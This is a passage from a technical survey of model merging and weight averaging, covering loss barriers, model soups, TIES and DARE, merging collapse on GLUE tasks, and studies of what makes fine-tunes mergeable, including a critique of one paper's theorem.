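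Li and Shen ran into this problem with the Pythia models. At one billion weights, their method reduced the barrier on WikiText to 0.23. They then tested the mixture on multiple-choice questions. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it answered 64.4% correctly, against 83.9% for an original model. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations and offers two answers, it scored 56.4% against 71.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Li and Shen conclude that a low barrier on WikiText doesn't guarantee that other abilities survive, and think that training the transformations more might help.

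Merging can also improve loss without improving accuracy on the same data. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on differently skewed halves of a labelled image dataset, then matched and merged them. The merged network had a lower test loss than either parent, but it wasn't more accurate.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss because the loss is an average. Suppose that one test input in a hundred is a dangerous request, and that merging raises the loss on those requests from 0.1 to 5 because the merged model no longer refuses them. The overall loss rises by only 0.01 × 4.9 = 0.049, about a quarter of the barrier that Li and Shen call near zero. But the barrier can be computed on any set of inputs, so a developer can measure it separately on requests that the model should refuse. Two models with almost no barrier on a general test set may have a large one on those requests.

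## Model soups and why averaging sometimes improves a model

Averaging two models does little harm when the loss barrier between them is close to zero, but a low barrier doesn't explain why an average sometimes outperforms every model in it. The best evidence for such improvements comes from models trained for the same task. The simplest case is averaging copies from a single training run.

### Averaging along one training run

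The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Noise in training keeps the weights moving around the low point of the loss, so developers usually shrink the learning rate towards the end to let them settle. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers in the ordinary way for about three quarters of the usual time, then held the learning rate constant and fairly high. During this phase they saved a copy of the weights after every epoch, and they averaged the copies, a method they called stochastic weight averaging. With the same amount of training, it raised the accuracy of a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) from 78.5% to 79.8%.

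In one experiment, the learning rate never fell. Single copies of the network stayed at about 65% accuracy, but the average of the copies from epoch 140 to epoch 300 reached 81.7%. Most of that gap is noise that ordinary training would also have removed by lowering the learning rate, which brings the same type of network to 80.8%. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) likewise suggests that averaging along a run may substitute for lowering the learning rate.

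A little statistics explains the effect. Suppose that the lowest point of the loss is θ*, and that each copy sits at θ* + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent and zero on average. If the loss is quadratic with curvature H, a single copy has an expected excess loss of ½E[eᵀHe]. The average of n copies has the error (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n, so its expected excess loss is

(1/n) · ½E[eᵀHe].

If their errors were independent, four copies with an excess loss of 0.2 each would give an average with an excess loss of 0.05. Real gains are smaller because copies saved close together have similar errors, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the copies share.

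This calculation doesn't account for another benefit of averaging: the averaged networks often did better on test images than conventionally trained ones, despite a slightly higher training loss. Izmailov and colleagues found that the landscapes of training loss and test error have similar shapes but are slightly shifted relative to each other. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a wide, flat region, where a small shift can put the network on a steep slope. The average lies nearer the middle, where the same shift has less effect.

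### Fine-tunes that share a basin

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) showed in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that separate fine-tunes of one base model, like copies from one run, can be close enough to average. They fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier for new tasks, including recognising objects in photographs and quick drawings and diagnosing disease from chest X-rays, and trained other networks for the same tasks from scratch. They found no barrier between two fine-tunes for the same task, and some mixtures of the two performed slightly better than either. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

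The distance between two networks in weight space only partly explains whether there is a barrier between them. For photographs, two fine-tuned networks were 193 units apart and two networks trained from scratch were 815 apart. For X-rays the distances were similar, at 200 and 255, yet only the networks trained from scratch had a barrier.

Neyshabur and colleagues also formally defined a basin as a convex region in which the loss stays close to the region's average and rises outside it. To find the boundary, they extended the line between two fine-tuned models past both ends. For photographs, the test error inside the basin averaged 21.1% and typically varied by no more than 0.4 percentage points. All their tasks used images, and fine-tuned text models share a basin less reliably. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* reports that fine-tuned BERT models fall into separate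 clusters.

### The model soups study

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the weights of different versions. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, choosing the learning rate, length of training, alterations to the images and other settings at random.

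A uniform soup averages all the fine-tuned models. A greedy soup starts with the model that is most accurate on a held-out set of images, in this case about 2% of the training images. The other models are then added to the average one at a time, from most to least accurate, and each is kept only if the average's accuracy on the held-out images doesn't fall. The greedy soup kept 5 of the 72 models.

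They tested the results on ImageNet and on five test sets that differ from it, for instance by showing objects as sketches. A difference like this between training and test data is called a distribution shift.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under distribution shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single fine-tune | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
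| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The uniform soup, which averages all the fine-tuned models without selecting among them, was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet. Under distribution shift, it was 3.6 points better than that model and also beat the greedy soup.

The same method worked on a much stronger model, ViT-G. The greedy procedure kept 14 of 58 fine-tunes, and averaging their weights produced a model that scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The fine-tune that did best on the held-out images scored 90.72%. Under distribution shift, the averaged model scored 85.02% and the single fine-tune scored 84.38%.

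The models that lowered the accuracy of uniform soups were mainly those fine-tuned with a high learning rate. They had moved far from the base model, and the error rose along the line between their weights and those of the other models. They were also less accurate on their own, so the greedy procedure tended to reject them. With ViT-G, it also rejected some models trained with one version of sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding flat regions of the loss, because adding them greatly reduced accuracy. It accepted others trained with a slightly different version.

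Some variety among the members helps, though. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two models gained more when the angle between their task vectors was closer to 90°. The midpoint rule predicts this. If two task vectors have length r and the angle between them is φ, the squared distance between the models is 2r²(1 − cos φ). With the same upward curvature h in every direction, the average therefore beats its members by

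¼hr²(1 − cos φ),

which is zero for identical models and ¼hr² at a right angle. Varying the settings makes the angle larger, but too high a learning rate takes the models out of the region where the loss curves upward.

### What greedy selection leaves out

A greedy soup can't score worse than its best member on the held-out images, because the procedure starts with that member and rejects every addition that lowers the score. Even if 19 in 20 possible additions lowered the score, one useful addition would be enough to improve it. The success of greedy soups therefore shows that a developer with held-out data can find good mixtures, but it is weak evidence of how likely a mixture chosen without testing is to be good.

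In experiments with text, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned each of five language models 32 times on each of four classification tasks, with learning rates that varied a thousandfold. The uniform soup did not beat the best fine-tuned model in any of the 20 cases. For T5-large on a test of grammatical judgement, the best of the 32 fine-tuned models scored 61.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0. The uniform soup of those 32 models scored 0.0, while the greedy soup drawn from them scored 62.7. Across the 20 cases, the greedy soup beat the best fine-tuned model in 10 and matched it in the rest.

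(A rejected model isn't necessarily incompatible with the others. It may have been rejected because it made the current soup slightly worse, and might have helped a different one.)

Selection also protects only the properties measured on the held-out data. Wortsman and colleagues chose members for accuracy, and their soups improved in accuracy but not in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Ensembles of the same models did improve calibration.

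### When a soup approximates an ensemble

For models whose weights are close together, averaging the weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the outputs, which is what an ensemble does. Izmailov and colleagues showed this by writing each model's weights as the average plus a deviation Δᵢ. To a first approximation, each model's output is the averaged model's output plus a term proportional to Δᵢ. The deviations add up to zero, so these terms cancel when we average the outputs, and only terms of order Δ² remain. Halving the distances between the models therefore halves the differences between their outputs, but shrinks the gap between the averaged model and the ensemble to a quarter. In the researchers' test, successive models gave the same answer for at most 87.3% of images, while the averaged model and the ensemble agreed on 95.3%.

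Wortsman and colleagues worked out which of the two has the lower loss. For the midpoint of two models, their formula is

L(soup) − L(ensemble) ≈ ⅛(β²V − C).

Here C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two models. V measures how much the models' scores differ across the answers that the soup gives substantial probability, and β is a constant that corrects the soup's confidence. The formula combines two gains over the members' average loss. The soup gains ⅛C, as in the midpoint rule, because the loss curves upward in the weights. The ensemble gains about ⅛β²V because the loss curves upward in the outputs. V is small when the members agree or the soup is confident, so the ensemble has little advantage in those cases.

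The formula predicted the measured differences well, except for models fine-tuned with the highest learning rate. When C is negative, the soup performs worse than its members, while the ensemble still performs better than them.

### Training noise and compatibility

If a high learning rate can ruin a soup, a low one might seem safest. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, a study published at the ICLR conference in 2026, found that models trained with too little noise gain almost nothing from averaging. They measure noise by the effective noise scale,

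S = η / (B(1 − μ)),

where η is the learning rate, B the number of examples in each batch, and μ the momentum, which is the share of the previous movement that carries over into the next step. With η = 0.1, B = 128 and μ = 0.9, S is about 0.008. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged.

They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, splitting each pair partway through training, and averaged the finished networks. Raising the learning rate made averaging less useful at a batch size of 16 but more useful at 128 or 256. Plotted against S, these results fell on roughly the same curve, which rose to a peak and then declined.

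Networks trained with a learning rate of 0.2 gained a median of 1.2 percentage points from averaging, compared with 0.2 points for a rate of 0.01, with batch size fixed at 128. Individual networks were about 75% accurate in both cases, so testing them separately would not have shown which pairs would average well. Smaller batches and higher momentum, which also make training noisier, had similar effects, with gains of about 1 point in the noisiest settings and almost none in the least noisy. The networks from noisier training had also learned more varied internal features, so averaging had more to combine.

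A large gain from averaging doesn't guarantee a good model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images, the gain rose almost in proportion to the learning rate, but the best average came from a moderate rate because the individual models trained at the highest rate were too poor. Zhang and colleagues offer no theory of why a moderate rate worked best, and their language model had only two layers, so the best noise level for a large model remains unknown.

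Noisy training is only partly like mixability, the selection of genes that do well with many different partners. In both cases, components that have had to work despite disturbance combine better afterwards. But sexual reproduction tests genes in new combinations and removes those that fail, whereas noisy training never tests a network in a mixture. Noisy networks also don't mix well with everything. When Zhang and colleagues merged CLIP models fine-tuned for two different tasks, the best results came from pairs with similar, moderately high learning rates, and models trained at the highest rate were the hardest to combine with the rest. Greedy selection does test combinations, but only against one particular soup, so it is closer to the cloned population, which keeps the pair A₁B₁ because those two genes happen to work well together.

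### Averaging in released models

Laboratories now release models made by averaging. Some average checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during a single training run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones. It reports that the average was stronger than any single checkpoint but doesn't give the size of the gain.

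Others average parallel runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2, an open language model. For the 7-billion-weight version, its developers ran the last stage of pre-training three times, with the data in different orders, and averaged the results. They averaged four runs for the 13- and 32-billion-weight versions, and report that averaging consistently beat the individual runs. The 7-billion-weight model's average benchmark score rose from 53.0 to 62.9 in this stage, but part of that gain came from the extra training. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports that a uniform soup of three runs beat each of them on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, scoring 80.2% when it reasoned before answering.

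The gain from averaging is small in the reports that measure it separately. *POINTS-Long* (2026) reports a gain of 0.3 to 0.7 points from averaging two models trained at different learning rates. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers three models for searching documents, reports improvements of 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.5% over the best member of each average, with the largest model gaining most. Three models are too few to establish that larger models gain more, but Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the inventors of stochastic weight averaging, predicted this trend in a newsletter article co-written by Morrison, arguing that larger models have larger regions of low loss.

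Some tests found no clear benefit. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) averaged pairs of models that differed only in their random seed and measured a gain of 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.9. Two such models disagreed on 9.5% of test decisions, and their average disagreed with each of them on 5.2%. So averaging can change about one decision in twenty with little change in accuracy. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested several averages and found small gains in German that came with a trade-off. The released model was the unmerged checkpoint. Laboratories may often not report failed attempts at averaging, so published gains probably overstate the typical gain.

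Adding more checkpoints eventually stops helping. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) illustrates why with a formula for the expected loss of an average of K checkpoints from each of N parallel runs:

B + γ(K − 1)² + V₁/(NK) + V₂/N.

B is a constant, γ sets the size of the penalty for adding checkpoints, V₁ is the noise within a run, and V₂ is the variation between runs. Taking more checkpoints from one run reduces only the V₁ term. With γ = 0.01 and V₁ = 1, the best K is 4 for a single run and 3 for four runs, because averaging across runs already removes much of the noise within them. The squared penalty is a simplifying assumption, so the formula explains the pattern but doesn't predict the best K for a real model.

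More elaborate methods can do worse than a plain average when merging checkpoints from one run. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), the best result from TIES, which discards small weight changes, was worse than the last unmerged checkpoint. Checkpoints from one run differ by many small changes that point in a consistent direction, and a plain average preserves them.

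Developers also average models from different stages of training. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a final model that blends three checkpoints, weighted 30%, 30% and 40%, to balance the benefits of reinforcement learning against an earlier checkpoint's slightly better performance in mathematics. For its commercial model Command A, Cohere averaged models specialized in different domains and searched for the proportions by hand. According to *Command A* (2025), giving a specialist more weight usually improved performance in its own domain, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict.

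### Averaging models aligned by different methods

Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, tested whether models trained for the same purpose by different methods still average well. They aligned copies of a 12-billion-weight Polish language model with human preferences using DPO, KTO and ORPO, three methods that learn from the same kind of human judgements but minimise different losses. A larger language model then judged whether each answer was at least as good as one written by a person.

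Averages of two models aligned by different methods scored 0.8 percentage points lower on safety than the mean score of the original models, a difference Motyka and colleagues did not consider significant. Proactivity fell by 11.7 points and conciseness by 6.5. Most of the declines came from pairs that included a DPO model, while averages of ORPO and KTO models were about as good overall as the original models.

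Motyka and colleagues also tried spherical interpolation, which preserves the length of the task vectors. The plain average of two perpendicular task vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.71, so it applies a weaker change than either parent received. Spherical interpolation gives each vector a coefficient of 0.71 instead of 0.5, which restores the length to 1. When they applied it to every weight, the merged models didn't work at all. The models worked once they used a plain average for the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and contain only a tiny share of its weights. With this fix, merges of ORPO and KTO models scored 12.6 points higher on proactivity than their members did on average, again with no substantial change in safety.

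The safety result is weak evidence because the test set had 181 prompts, only some of them hazardous. For a model that passes 90% of 181 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small rise in dangerous answers. Motyka and colleagues also trained all the models on the same preference data, which covered safety, so none of their averages combined a model that had learned to refuse dangerous requests with one that hadn't.

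## Interference and collapse when models for different tasks are merged

The models in a soup have all learned the same task, so a change that helps one will often help the others. When models are fine-tuned for different tasks, a change that helps with spotting paraphrases may not help with judging grammar, and may interfere with it. Merging collapse is a severe drop in performance on a task, whichever merging method the developer uses.

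### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE on three weights

Suppose a base model has three weights, and two fine-tunes of it have the task vectors A and B in the table. The other rows show the change each merging method makes to the base model.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = ½ | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.275 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
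| DARE, one random draw, λ = ½ | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Task arithmetic, the method of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), is the usual recipe of adding scaled task vectors, here with the same λ for both. It does nothing to counteract interference. On weight 1, the two changes mostly cancel. On weight 2, A's small change of 0.1, which may be noise, dilutes B's 0.6 to 0.35. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identifies both problems, conflicting signs and redundant values that dilute important ones, as the main sources of interference. Its method has three steps.

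1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. The usual share to keep is 20%, but here we keep two of the three, which leaves A = (0.8, 0, −0.6) and B = (−0.5, 0.6, 0). This step deals with redundant values.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up what remains and take the sign of the total. On weight 1, 0.8 − 0.5 is positive, so plus wins. This step deals with sign disagreement.
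3. Merge. For each weight, average only the changes that have the winning sign, ignoring zeros. Then multiply by λ and add the result to the base model.

For weight 1, though, the election keeps A's change and discards B's. B's own model has a change of −0.5 there and the merged model has +0.8, a difference of 1.3. With task arithmetic, the difference was only 0.65. If weight 1 matters a lot to B's task, TIES serves that task worse than task arithmetic does.

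DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p = ½, a random draw might keep the changes to weights 1 and 3 of A, giving (1.6, 0, −1.2), and to weights 1 and 2 of B, giving (−1, 1.2, 0). The last row of the table is half their sum. DARE removes redundant changes so that fewer of them conflict, but it doesn't take their signs into account, and in this draw the conflict on weight 1 remains.

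Yu and colleagues show that the rescaling keeps the expected output of a linear layer the same, but this is an average over many random draws, and a developer makes only one. A single change δ becomes a random number with variance δ²p/(1 − p), so at a drop rate of p = 0.9 its standard deviation is three times δ. These errors largely cancel in a layer that adds up thousands of inputs, if the changes are small. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually moves a weight by less than 0.002, and that DARE could then drop 90% of the changes, or even 99% in a model with 70 billion weights, with little harm. Further pre-training moved weights by around 0.03, and DARE stopped working. This may be why the merge of Llama2's chat version with Meditron, which had a lot of extra training on medical text, did better with a plain blend than with DARE and TIES.

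Overlap also becomes more likely as more models are merged. At p = 0.9, two task vectors both keep a given weight only 1% of the time, but with eight task vectors, at least two keep it 19% of the time. *EMR-Merging* (2024), which merged eight fine-tunes of the language model RoBERTa, suggests that random dropping may no longer resolve the conflicts when there are many models. In its tests, TIES beat task arithmetic on five of the eight tasks and lost on the other three.

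### The case for blaming sign conflicts

The best evidence that signs matter comes from an experiment by Yadav and colleagues. They fine-tuned a language model separately on eleven tasks, and the resulting models scored 71.4 on average. Merging them with TIES produced a model that scored 66.4, while a single model trained on all eleven tasks together scored 73.1. When they repeated the merge using the jointly trained model's signs instead of the ones TIES elected, the score rose to 72.0.

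Correct signs are nearly enough to repair the merge. But the borrowed signs carry one bit of information per weight from joint training, which no merging method has, so the repair doesn't show that disagreement between the original signs caused the failure.

Removing the steps of TIES one at a time showed that the election, which sets the direction of the merged change, mattered less than the change's overall size. Without the election, the score fell by 1.4 points on T5-base and by 1.1 in the eleven-task experiment. Fixing the scaling factor λ at 1 instead of tuning it lowered the scores by 2.5 and 5.2 points.

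Sign conflicts are also too common to explain why some merges fail and others don't. *Souper-Model* (2025) reports that in a three-model merge, one model's sign differed from the other two in 53% of the active weights, compared with the 75% expected if signs were random. Yadav and colleagues found conflicts even between models fine-tuned for the same task, which often average well. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* found that methods designed to reduce interference typically brought no notable improvement over the base model, and that only plain task arithmetic reliably improved on it.

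### Merging collapse on eight language tasks

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that fail under every merging method. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The models were two versions of Llama (3 and 8 billion weights), three of Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion) and three sizes of T5. They then merged each model's eight fine-tuned versions into one with each of five methods: plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and spherical interpolation.

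They also took 64 public fine-tunes of Mistral-7B made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small add-on to some of the weight matrices. They drew 25 random groups of eight from these models and merged each group by averaging, task arithmetic and TIES.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Task | What the model decides | Fine-tuned | Averaged | TIES | DARE |
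|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 88.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 28.4 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 91.9 | 90.1 | 88.2 | 57.8 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 90.4 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 95.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 | 50.5 |
| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | 88.7 | 62.4 | 70.8 | 76.0 |
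| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 93.9 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 92.1 |
| SST-2 | Is the review positive? | 97.1 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 92.4 |
| WNLI | Does a sentence follow, given what a pronoun refers to? | 84.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 19.7 |

Cao and colleagues measure damage as the percentage of the fine-tuned model's score that the merged model loses. The average loss over the eight tasks was between 13% and 35% for every base model and every method except DARE, where it was between 21% and 66%. In about two thirds of the LoRA groups, the loss on the worst task was more than 30%, and only one group kept the loss on every task within 10%.

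The paper used an analysis of variance to test whether the task or the method was responsible. This test compares the differences between group averages with the scatter inside the groups. Its p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least that large if the grouping made no difference. For the GLUE losses, the p-value was about 10⁻³⁶ when grouped by task and 0.575 when grouped by method. For the LoRA groups, it was about 10⁻⁷ by task and 0.987 by method. The paper concludes that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the method.

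The task effect is beyond doubt, but the claim about methods is too strong. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for method when it is run on the losses listed for the three Qwen models with all five methods included, because DARE did so much worse than the rest. There are also large differences on single tasks that the averages don't show. With Qwen2.5-7B, QNLI lost 7% under plain averaging and 32% under TIES. In the table, DARE does very badly on CoLA but has the best merged scores on MRPC, QQP and RTE.

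The GLUE merges all contained the same eight tasks, so we can't tell from them whether WNLI would suffer in any merge or is incompatible with these seven other tasks in particular.

### What a score below chance means

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B got 60 of the 71 questions in the WNLI test set right, and the merged model got 9 right. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that had forgotten the task and guessed would score about 50%. The probability of getting 9 or fewer right by guessing is about four in a hundred billion, so lost knowledge can't be the whole explanation for the merged model's score.

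Another possible explanation is that the merged model no longer answers in the required format. Any reply other than one of the two permitted labels counts as wrong. This is the most likely reason Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly 0.0% on both CoLA and SST-2 after merging with DARE, since even a model that always gave the same valid answer would get some questions right.

Another possibility is that the merged model still knows the answers but reports them backwards. In the usual release of GLUE, the label 1 means "follows" in WNLI and "does not follow" in RTE and QNLI. A merged model that picked up the convention of RTE and QNLI would get WNLI systematically wrong. The numbers fit this rather well. Plain averaging scored 38.0%, 19.7% and 12.7% on WNLI for the Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. With every answer reversed, those scores become 62%, 80% and 87%, rising with the size of the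 model as surviving knowledge would. This works only if Cao and colleagues had the models answer with the numerical labels. (WNLI also has a quirk that could produce low scores: some of its test sentences appear in the training set with the opposite answer, so a model that relies on memory will do worse than chance.)

The failure on QQP is different. All five methods left Qwen2.5-7B at 63.2%, the score a model gets by always answering "not a duplicate". The merged model has probably lost the ability to tell duplicate questions from non-duplicates, or at least its answers no longer reflect the difference.

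These failures call for different remedies. A wrong label convention may take very little extra training to fix, while restoring lost knowledge may take a great deal. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these failures, but anyone with the merged models could do so by counting the invalid replies and tabulating the valid ones against the correct answers.

### Hidden states as a predictor

Cao and colleagues then tested what predicts collapse by merging all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B fine-tunes and comparing each pair's losses with five measures of conflict. Four of the measures are based on the weights, and they include the share of weights on which two task vectors have opposite signs and the cosine similarity between the vectors. The fifth is based on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. To calculate it, they ran five examples from each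 task through both models and measured how far apart the last-layer hidden states were.

| Measure | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | Spherical | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | 0.460 | 0.659 | 0.379 | 0.408 | 0.882 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.459 | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.444 | 0.635 |
| Difference in magnitude | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.085 | 0.834 |
| Hidden-state distance | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.145 |

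The entries are p-values for the correlation with merging loss. Only hidden-state distance is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and this holds for every method except DARE.

The contrast is less sharp than the p-values suggest. With 28 pairs, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 and a p-value of 0.085 to about 0.33, so hidden states have the stronger correlation, but the difference in magnitude is not irrelevant. The 28 pairs also come from only eight models, and the six pairs with the least similar hidden states all include WNLI. The correlation therefore largely reflects that WNLI is unusual and merges badly. If it merges badly because of a reversed label, a measurement taken just before the answer would detect that too.

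For merges of eight models, each task's difficulty score was 1 divided by its average hidden-state similarity to the other tasks. WNLI scored 4.89, and no other GLUE task scored above 2.51. The score also identified the worst task in one LoRA group, which scored 8.15 and lost 76% under plain averaging. But it predicted losses poorly for the rest of that group, where a task that scored 1.62 lost 30% and one that scored 2.78 lost only 9%.

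In another group, replacing the most difficult task with an easier one cut the worst loss under TIES from 71% to less than 20%. This is useful to a developer who can choose what to merge, but it is a weak test of the theory because removing the worst task would probably help regardless of what replaced it.

Chaichana and colleagues argue that a weight's function varies between fine-tunes. If so, opposite signs needn't mean opposite effects, which may be why comparing signs predicts so little.

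### A theorem about hidden states

Cao and colleagues support their finding with a theorem. Let Δ be the largest distance between the hidden states of any two of the models, as a root-mean-square over inputs, and let d be the number of values in a hidden state. The distortion of a merged model is its mean squared distance from whichever original it resembles least. The theorem states that some weighted average of the models has a distortion of at most

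Δ² · d/(2(d + 1)),

and that no merged model can have a distortion below Δ²/4.

The proof of the upper bound contains a mistake. It assumes that the models are linearly mode connected, and infers that the hidden state of any mixture of their weights is the same mixture of the original hidden states. A flat loss between the models doesn't imply this. Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and suppose its only task is to classify inputs as positive or not. The weights (1, 1) and (3, 3) both have zero error, as does every mixture of them. For an input of 1, the two networks compute 1 and 9. The midpoint (2, 2) computes 4, while linearity would require 5.

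Hidden states may still be roughly linear in practice. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that when two task vectors are added to a model, its internal features are close to the sum of the features that each vector produces alone. This was observed in certain fine-tuned models, so a theorem that depends on it should state it as an assumption.

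There is also a gap between the bounds. For large d, the upper bound is close to Δ²/2, twice the lower bound of Δ²/4, yet the theorem gives Δ²/4 as the minimum that a merge can reach. Three hidden states at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 are a counterexample. Here Δ is 1, and the best compromise is the centre, whose squared distance from each corner is 1/3, more than 1/4. The proof also chooses the best mixture separately for each input, whereas a merged model has to use one mixture for all of them.

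The lower bound is sound because it needs only the triangle inequality, which implies that no point can be close to both of two points that are far apart. It therefore applies to every model, merged or not. A model trained jointly on all the tasks must also have hidden states far from those of at least one specialist, yet in Yadav and colleagues' experiment such a model outperformed the specialists on average. Large distortion is therefore compatible with good performance, so the theorem can't explain collapse or support the correlation.

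### Does mergeability belong to the model, the pair or the method?

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, argue that how well a fine-tune merges depends mostly on the fine-tune itself. They made 639 LoRA fine-tunes of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, each correcting the answer to one factual question. They merged each with random sets of others, typically 50 at a time, and recorded how often the correction survived. Some corrections nearly always survived and others nearly always vanished, more often than expected by chance.

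The best predictor of whether a correction survived merging was how close the base model already was to the right answer. Corrections survived more often when the base model had scored the right answer almost as high as its own wrong one. Similarly, among 81 LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B from the collection that Cao and colleagues used, performance fell less on tasks where the base model was already fairly good.

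Rahamim and colleagues also merged their most robust fine-tunes with partners of varying robustness, and the robust ones performed equally well regardless of partner. They read this as evidence that partners hardly matter. However, they had selected those fine-tunes for performing well after merges with random partners, so the selection itself explains some of the stability. Merging fragile fine-tunes with varied partners would have been a better test.

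Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, dispute the idea that mergeability is an intrinsic trait. They fine-tuned two sizes of the image model CLIP on 20 tasks, merged all 190 pairs at each size using five methods, and computed 28 measures of how the models in each pair were related. For each method, they fitted a weighted sum of the measures to predict how much accuracy the merged model kept, then tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70.

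The useful measures varied with the method. On average, two methods had 64% of their five most important measures in common, and some measures counted in favour of one method and against another. Plain averaging and DARE had similar profiles, as did TIES and task arithmetic.

Gradient distance was the only strong predictor that all the methods shared. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss along each weight, and models with very different gradients merged badly under every method. Leaving out all the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by about 0.15 for one model size and 0.13 for the other. Leaving out the geometry of the task vectors, which includes cosine similarity, lowered it by only about 0.01, much as Cao and colleagues would expect. Leaving out the measures based on hidden states made no difference for one model size and lowered it by 0.06 for the other, so the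 best predictor for GLUE was a minor one here.

The two studies of mergeability conflict less than their framing suggests. A fine-tune can merge poorly with most models and still do better with some partners or methods than with others. Rahamim and colleagues mainly used one merging method and averaged results over partners, which highlights properties of the individual fine-tune. Because Zhou and colleagues measured only pairs of models, they could only explain mergeability by properties of the pair.

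### Do larger models merge better?

Rahamim and colleagues cite two studies, including *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), that found that larger and stronger base models are easier to merge. The results for GLUE are mixed. Under plain averaging, the average loss fell from 29% to 20% between the smallest and largest T5 models, but it rose from 17% to 22% between the two Llama models and from 14% to 17% to 19% across the three Qwen models.

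WNLI accounts for most of the rise in Qwen's losses. Without it, the losses are almost flat, at 8.8%, 9.2% and 9.6%. If the larger models were giving well-informed answers with the labels reversed, their apparent decline would be a sign of greater knowledge. The GLUE results are therefore poor evidence against the studies that favour larger models, though they show that a 14-billion-weight model can still fail badly on individual tasks.

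### Broken text behind a better average

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to what a merged model writes. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) merged language models to make them fit human preferences better. They used sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and merged them with task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES. Some merges interpolated between models, and others extrapolated, pushing a change further than training had taken it. They found that merging can cause text degeneration, meaning repetitive or incoherent output, in some cases even while overall performance appears to improve.

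Average scores and average losses can both hide rare failures. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of failure, which unequally affects a model's ability to refuse harmful requests and its ability to recognise harm.

### Epistasis or a difference in scale?

None of these experiments isolates epistasis, the part of a merge's effect that the task vectors' separate effects don't explain. They compare a merged model with a specialist, which can perform better for two reasons that don't involve epistasis.

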